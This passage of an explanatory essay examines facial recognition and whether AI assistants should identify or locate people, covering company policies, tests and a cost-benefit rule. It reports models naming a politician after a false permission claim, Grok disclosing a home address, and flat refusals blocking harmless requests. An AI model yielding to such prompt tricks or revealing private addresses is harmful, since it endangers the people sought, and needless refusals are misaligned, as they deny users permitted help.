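Officers have broken the rules. Florence and Jacksonville Beach both had policies that allowed a match to be used only as a lead. In Reno, the arresting officer testified that a match required corroboration and that there was none in Killinger's case, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. But the Florence and Jacksonville Beach departments were responsible for enforcing their own policies, so these cases are poor evidence of how well court-enforced rules work. Detroit is a better test, but its results are not yet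 clear.

Corroboration would probably have prevented the arrests of Lipps, Richardson and Osorio, who all had bank or work records from another state. A rule would protect a bystander who has no alibi only if it required evidence linking the suspect to the crime, as Detroit's rule does for lineups.

Better software alone is a weaker safeguard. In *Plausible Cause*, written before most of these arrests, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines a tool that gives New York police an address to search, "285 Court St., Apt. 2L". When the judge asks for probable cause, the officers can point only to how often the tool is right. He argues that a judge also needs an explanation that can be weighed against innocent ones.

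Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, argues that machines are not magical and that an explanation must answer a particular question. A judge assessing a face match would learn little from how a neural network computed a score of 0.89, and more from an explanation of how a man who lives in Nebraska came to be in a Kentucky bank.

The claim that accuracy encourages surveillance also has some support. Western Australia's police could scan nearly 1.4 million faces in five months partly because so few alerts were wrong. Thousands of false alerts would have left officers little time for anything else. Greater use can also cancel out the benefit of better accuracy to bystanders. If the error rate falls by 90% but police run 20 times as many searches, the number of errors doubles. Funding and politics also affect how much police use the technology.

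Many critics would still object to facial recognition if it made fewer errors. Hu (2025), in *Facial Recognition AI*, warns of unprecedented risks to privacy and personal autonomy, especially in cities. A perfectly accurate system would make those risks worse, because it could identify everybody who attended a protest or visited a clinic. A ban on live scanning, or on galleries of people who have never been arrested, addresses that concern directly, while corroboration rules do not.

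But local bans are easy to get around. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, where the technology was restricted, asked other agencies to run searches for them. National measures have limits too. Canada has banned Clearview and European countries have sanctioned it, according to SCOCAblog's *Using Proposition 11 to revive California’s privacy right*, but US police still use its search engine. A ban covering only the police would also leave banks, casinos and householders free to run searches and pass on the results.

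Prohibition would also do some harm, although nobody has measured it properly. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, police around Cleveland say that matches are not evidence and only give them direction. Some of those leads must help to solve crimes that would otherwise stay unsolved. If face search contributes to one solved crime in every hundred, comparing a state like Vermont with its neighbours probably wouldn't reveal the effect, because ordinary changes from year to year would hide it.

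## When an AI assistant should refuse to identify or locate someone

Most of the legal duties described above fall on police forces, shops and companies that sell data. If a private person asks a chatbot who someone is or where they live, the answer depends mostly on the developer's own rules and on how well the model follows them.

### What the companies' rules cover

Most of these rules are usage policies, which restrict how customers may use a product. A company can close the account of someone who breaks them, but a ban on stalking does not by itself make a model withhold an address. The developer also has to decide how the model should behave and train it to behave that way.

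OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) contains the most detailed published guidance of this sort on private information. Under it, the model should not give out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". What counts as private depends on context. If a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, the model should give the office number rather than refuse. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels.

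OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec and published the current version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and found them similar in practice. He notes that the top-level rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information and less on preventing physical harm, which he thinks is a bad change. The two concerns are hard to separate when a stalker asks for an address.

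Anthropic has the plainest rule on faces. Its developer guide, *Vision*, states that the model Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so", with no exception for celebrities or politicians. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban face databases built without consent and live biometric identification in public spaces, but do not mention naming an individual in a photograph.

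Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids users from seeking non-public contact details without permission, or from identifying or locating anonymous people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It allows journalism that does not serve those purposes. The current text is dated 12 November 2026, according to the *Provision record* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies.

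Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed on 17 December 2024, is much shorter. The rules for Grok now appear under the name SpaceXSI, the chatbot's developer according to the company's *Terms of Service*. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, bans stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details, often so that others will harass them).

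| Company | Naming a face | Giving a private address | Locating a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans face databases without consent and live identification in public | Model should refuse, even if the address is online (2025 text) | No specific rule |
| Anthropic | Model refuses to name people in images | Bans seeking non-public contact details without permission | No specific rule, but bans locating anonymous people to harm them |
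| Google | Bans using biometrics without legally required consent | Bans violating privacy rights | No specific rule, but bans tracking people without consent |
| SpaceXSI | No specific rule | Bans privacy violations and doxing | No specific rule |

None of these documents has a specific rule on working out where a photograph was taken. Their general bans clearly cover a man who wants to find his former partner's new flat, but they give less guidance if he uploads a picture of a balcony and asks where it is without saying why. Anthropic's ban on locating people depends on the user's purpose, which the model can only infer from the conversation.

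### How the models behave in tests

Developers can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a report on the model's testing, OpenAI found it could make the model refuse more than 98 per cent of requests to identify people in photographs. The test photographs included celebrities, members of Congress and, as examples of private individuals, employees. An OpenAI researcher told the New York Times that the model could recognise public figures. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that the company feared legal trouble in places that require consent to use biometric data.

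Whether an assistant refuses to identify someone can depend on how the request is worded. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would not name Barack Obama in a campaign photograph, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Both named him once the instructions claimed that they had permission and told them to begin with "The people in the image are". The same instructions did not produce a name for a man who wasn't famous. GPT-4.1 replied that it didn't know, and Claude described his jacket. The refusals had withheld a former president's name, but the private man was protected mainly by the models' inability to identify him.

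Futurism had found that Grok answered requests for addresses far more readily than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused. But he hadn't named anyone, so no model could have given a meaningful answer, whatever its rules.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find someone's address. Gemini named four people-search sites and explained how to look up a homeowner in county tax records. ChatGPT listed similar types of source and warned that brokers' data is "often outdated or inaccurate". It named no brokers until Sherman asked for the top ten.

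Models seem to locate photographs more readily. Grainge and colleagues asked 25 models for a "speculative guess" about each picture. An unlabelled column in their results appears to give the share of pictures for which each model produced no usable answer: zero for GPT-4.1, 33 per cent for o3 and 61 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI made all three, so a company-wide policy can't explain the difference. Some of the missing answers may have been badly formatted replies rather than refusals.

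To test whether a model responds to context, a tester would have to change one circumstance at a time. The tester could submit the same picture of a balcony as someone trying to remember a holiday flat, as a reporter, or as a man who writes that his wife has left him. The tester could also keep the question the same and replace the balcony with a monument, a women's refuge or a child's bedroom. A model that refused all of these requests would score perfectly on privacy but be useless to the reporter. The tests above mostly counted refusals, so they provide little evidence about whether a model refuses the right requests.

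### The privacy argument and the error argument

One reason to refuse is that a correct answer can harm the person being sought. A woman who has moved away from a violent man is in more danger if the chatbot gives him her current address than if it gives him an old one, so a more accurate model increases this risk.

Another reason is that a wrong answer can harm a bystander, such as the family now living at her old address. This argument weakens as accuracy improves. A developer that defends its refusals only on the grounds that chatbots make things up will have to drop them or find a better reason once its model is nearly always right. OpenAI's 2025 rule rests on privacy, since it applies to correct information that anyone could find online. Under the same passage, the model should also cite sources for any personal data it does provide, which addresses errors.

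A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, combines the two arguments. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. If it is right, it does an amount of good B and an amount of harm T to the person sought. If it is wrong, it does an amount of harm W to a bystander. The assistant should answer only if:

p(B − T) > (1 − p)W

When B is greater than T, this is the same as:

p > W / (W + B − T)

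This is the earlier rule for acting on a match, with a term added for harm to the person sought. If B − T is 1 and W is 20, p must exceed about 95 per cent (20/21). If T is greater than B, no accuracy is enough, because the left side of the first formula is negative and the right side can't be.

| Request (invented values) | B | T | W | Answer only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street address of a lost friend | 2 | 1 | 20 | 95% |
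| City where the friend lives | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Where a news photograph of a flood was taken | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Address of a woman in hiding | 1 | 100 | 20 | No accuracy is enough |

Grok gave a current home address in about 30 per cent of Futurism's searches, far below the 95 per cent needed in the case of the lost friend.

An assistant usually can't tell a search for a lost friend from a search for a woman in hiding, because both requests may consist of a name and the word "address". T therefore has to be based on an average over everyone who might make that request. Suppose a right answer does 1 unit of good for an honest user and 2,000 units of harm if the user is violent. If one user in 10,000 is violent, the average harm is 0.2 and the required accuracy is about 96 per cent (20/20.8). If one in 1,000 is violent, the average harm is 2, which exceeds the benefit, so the assistant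 should never answer. The decision depends heavily on how common violent users are, and developers do not have a good estimate of this.

Some people would reject the rule even if every number in it were known. At 99 per cent accuracy, if an assistant gave a million answers about lost friends, the correct ones would do 990,000 units of net good and the wrong ones 200,000 units of harm, so the rule would allow them. But the harm would fall on 10,000 bystanders who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it. Anyone who thinks strangers have a right not to bear such risks for other people's convenience will want a much higher threshold, or a ban.

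The rule also requires a reliable value for p. Until developers have tested whether a model's stated confidence is accurate for ordinary names and photographs, the risk of error alone is a good reason to refuse requests for home addresses.

The wording of a refusal can also reveal information. If an assistant replies "no reliable answer" when it finds nothing and "I can't share that" when it finds an address, a stalker who gets the second reply learns that the address is online and worth looking for. An assistant that does not give out home addresses should decide to refuse before it searches, and use the same message every time.

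### A city, a description or a yes

A less specific answer is usually more accurate and less dangerous. When Jin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on pictures from European cities, it placed 55 per cent within 1 km of the correct location and 74 per cent within 10 km. With the invented values in the table, the model's accuracy would be high enough to name the city but not the street.

Naming only the city can still reveal too much if the user already knows the person's name. Suppose 60 people in the United States share the name of the woman in hiding, and she has moved to a city with 1 per cent of the country's population. On average, fewer than one of the other 59 would live there (59 × 0.01 = 0.59), so a people-search site would often show the user only one or two addresses. Naming the city would reveal little about an unnamed stranger in a city of a million people. An assistant should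 therefore consider what the user has already revealed before it treats a city as harmless.

An assistant can help identify a person without naming them. It does no harm to tell a user that a woman in a photograph has a green coat and a lanyard, because the user can see that. If the assistant adds that the lanyard's colours belong to a particular hospital and that the badge beneath it is for midwives, it has narrowed the search to perhaps a hundred people. A sensible limit would be to describe what is visible but not combine clues to work out who the person is.

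The user may instead propose a location and ask the assistant to check it, which suits fact-checkers because they often start with a claim that a picture shows a particular place. Checking a guessed address still tells the user whether the guess is right, even though the assistant seems to reveal less when the user supplies the answer. OpenAI's 2025 text uses similar reasoning to let the model translate or summarise restricted material that a user has supplied, but it forbids the model to fill in missing parts, and checking a guessed address would fill in such a part.

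AI assistants are also unreliable at checking a suggested location. In the *GeoContext* test, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5 per cent of true claims about where a picture was taken and 35.1 per cent of false ones. If a user has four equally likely places in mind and asks about one of them, the model's acceptance raises the chance that the place is right from 25 to only 47 per cent, while a rejection lowers it to about 3 per cent. At these rates, a fact-checker could use the assistant to rule places out, but it is much less reliable for confirming them.

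A stalker could use an AI assistant to check whether a picture matches a suspected location. If he had narrowed someone's home down to four blocks of flats, he could ask about each in turn and visit any that the assistant did not rule out. Checking locations is therefore safer for public scenes, such as a street after an air strike, than for pictures of someone's home.

### Access for vetted users

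Developers can also restrict a capability to people they have vetted, as Graylark did when it withdrew the free version of GeoSpy. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its rules after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. It must also approve any police use. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its policy lists none for reporters or people searching for missing relatives. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

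Vetting mainly helps with privacy, because fewer dangerous people can get an answer, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. The police who made the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States were legitimate users, and an officer's mistake can do much more damage than a householder's. If vetting raised B − T from 1 to 2 but the harm of an error rose from 20 to 200, the required accuracy would increase from 95 to 99 per cent. Vetted users would therefore need stricter rules on corroboration than the public.

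A check at sign-up also can't show why an approved user runs a particular search. A reporter may look up a neighbour, or an officer a former wife. The developer would have to record each search with a reason and have someone outside the user's organisation inspect a sample. Those records would list people somebody wanted to find, so the developer would have to protect the records and delete them after a set time.

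### What refusal costs

The harms of refusing are harder to document than the harms of answering, because newspapers have no victim to interview when a search never happened. Some are clear from the rules themselves. A reporter who asks Claude which ministers appear in an old summit photograph will get no names, although the picture was taken at a public event and naming them would harm nobody. A blind reader who wants to know who is in a newspaper picture will get a description of clothes. In both cases T is close to zero, so a flat ban on naming people from their faces blocks requests that the rule above would allow.

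Reporters often have better sources than a face search for the names that matter most. The *Star Tribune* identified the ICE officer in Minneapolis from court records, which were more reliable than a face search on a picture of a masked man would have been. But a refusal hurts a small newsroom without a researcher more than a large one that can pay for databases.

Fact-checkers have more to lose from a ban on locating photographs. When Grok wrongly placed pictures from Gaza in Yemen, a refusal would have spared the people who had shared them from false accusations. A correct answer would have helped them more, by giving them evidence against anyone who doubted the pictures. Most photographs of war and disaster show public places, and refusing to locate them protects few people. Exceptions include pictures that would reveal where a family is sheltering.

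A chatbot can't tell from the text alone whether a request to find a missing person comes from a worried family or an abuser. For the family of a missing teenager, learning where a photograph was taken may be worth almost any risk to a stranger's privacy, but a violent husband can also write that his wife is missing and that he is worried about her. Some adults who disappear have left on purpose, and their relatives may be the reason. The police or a missing-persons charity can find the person, ask whether they want contact and pass on a message. The family then learns that the person is alive, and the person decides whether to reveal the address.

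A court case normally can't go ahead until the defendant has received the papers, so a tenant suing a former landlord who has moved away, or a mother seeking child support, may need a home address. ChatGPT suggested to Sherman that people with a legal reason should turn to lawyers, courts, licensed investigators or process servers, who deliver court papers. These professionals are legally accountable and can check an address before they use it, but most charge a fee. A refusal is therefore harder on the tenant than on a company with a legal department. But a wrong address would not help the tenant, because a court might later have to undo its judgment.

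### The objection that the data is already public

A common objection to refusing is that the chatbot reveals nothing new. Futurism sets out the argument that Grok only searches personal information already on the web, in databases that generally don't violate federal privacy law. By that reasoning, someone who wants an address will get it anyway, and a refusal just wastes an honest user's time.

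Sherman, writing for EPIC, answers that ease of access changes the risk. Brokers have already made paper records much easier to reach, and a chatbot removes the remaining work of choosing a site and reading the results. He accepts that a violent person could learn about broker sites from a search engine or a social media post, and he mainly blames the brokers. But he still objects to chatbots giving clear instructions to a very large number of people, some of whom will misuse them.

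The objection is strongest against refusals that are easy to get around. If Gemini won't give an address but lists four sites that will, a determined stalker loses only a few minutes. A user whose request ChatGPT refuses can try Grok. Sherman doesn't measure how many people give up after a refusal, so it is unknown how much protection these refusals provide.

If an address is easy to find elsewhere, honest users lose little when the chatbot refuses. If nine in ten users would find it anyway, the answer makes a difference for only one in ten, which reduces B, T and W to a tenth of their former values. The required accuracy stays the same because all three fall by the same factor. Public availability therefore makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make answering the better choice.

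The same arithmetic limits Sherman's argument. A chatbot that makes it much easier for stalkers to find people also makes it easier for old friends and process servers. Refusal is worthwhile only if the extra effort deters dangerous users more than honest ones. It probably does little to stop a patient stalker with weeks to search, but it may do more to stop someone who is furious at night and calmer by morning. A process server will do the extra work because it is part of the job.

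A chatbot's answer can also differ from the public record. If the chatbot leaves out a data broker's warning that an address is only "possible", it can cause a mistake that a reader of the original page could have avoided.

The objection is weakest when the assistant replies publicly. A determined reader could probably have found Dave Portnoy's house from newspaper reports, but Grok's post showed what seemed to be the full address to people who had never looked for it.
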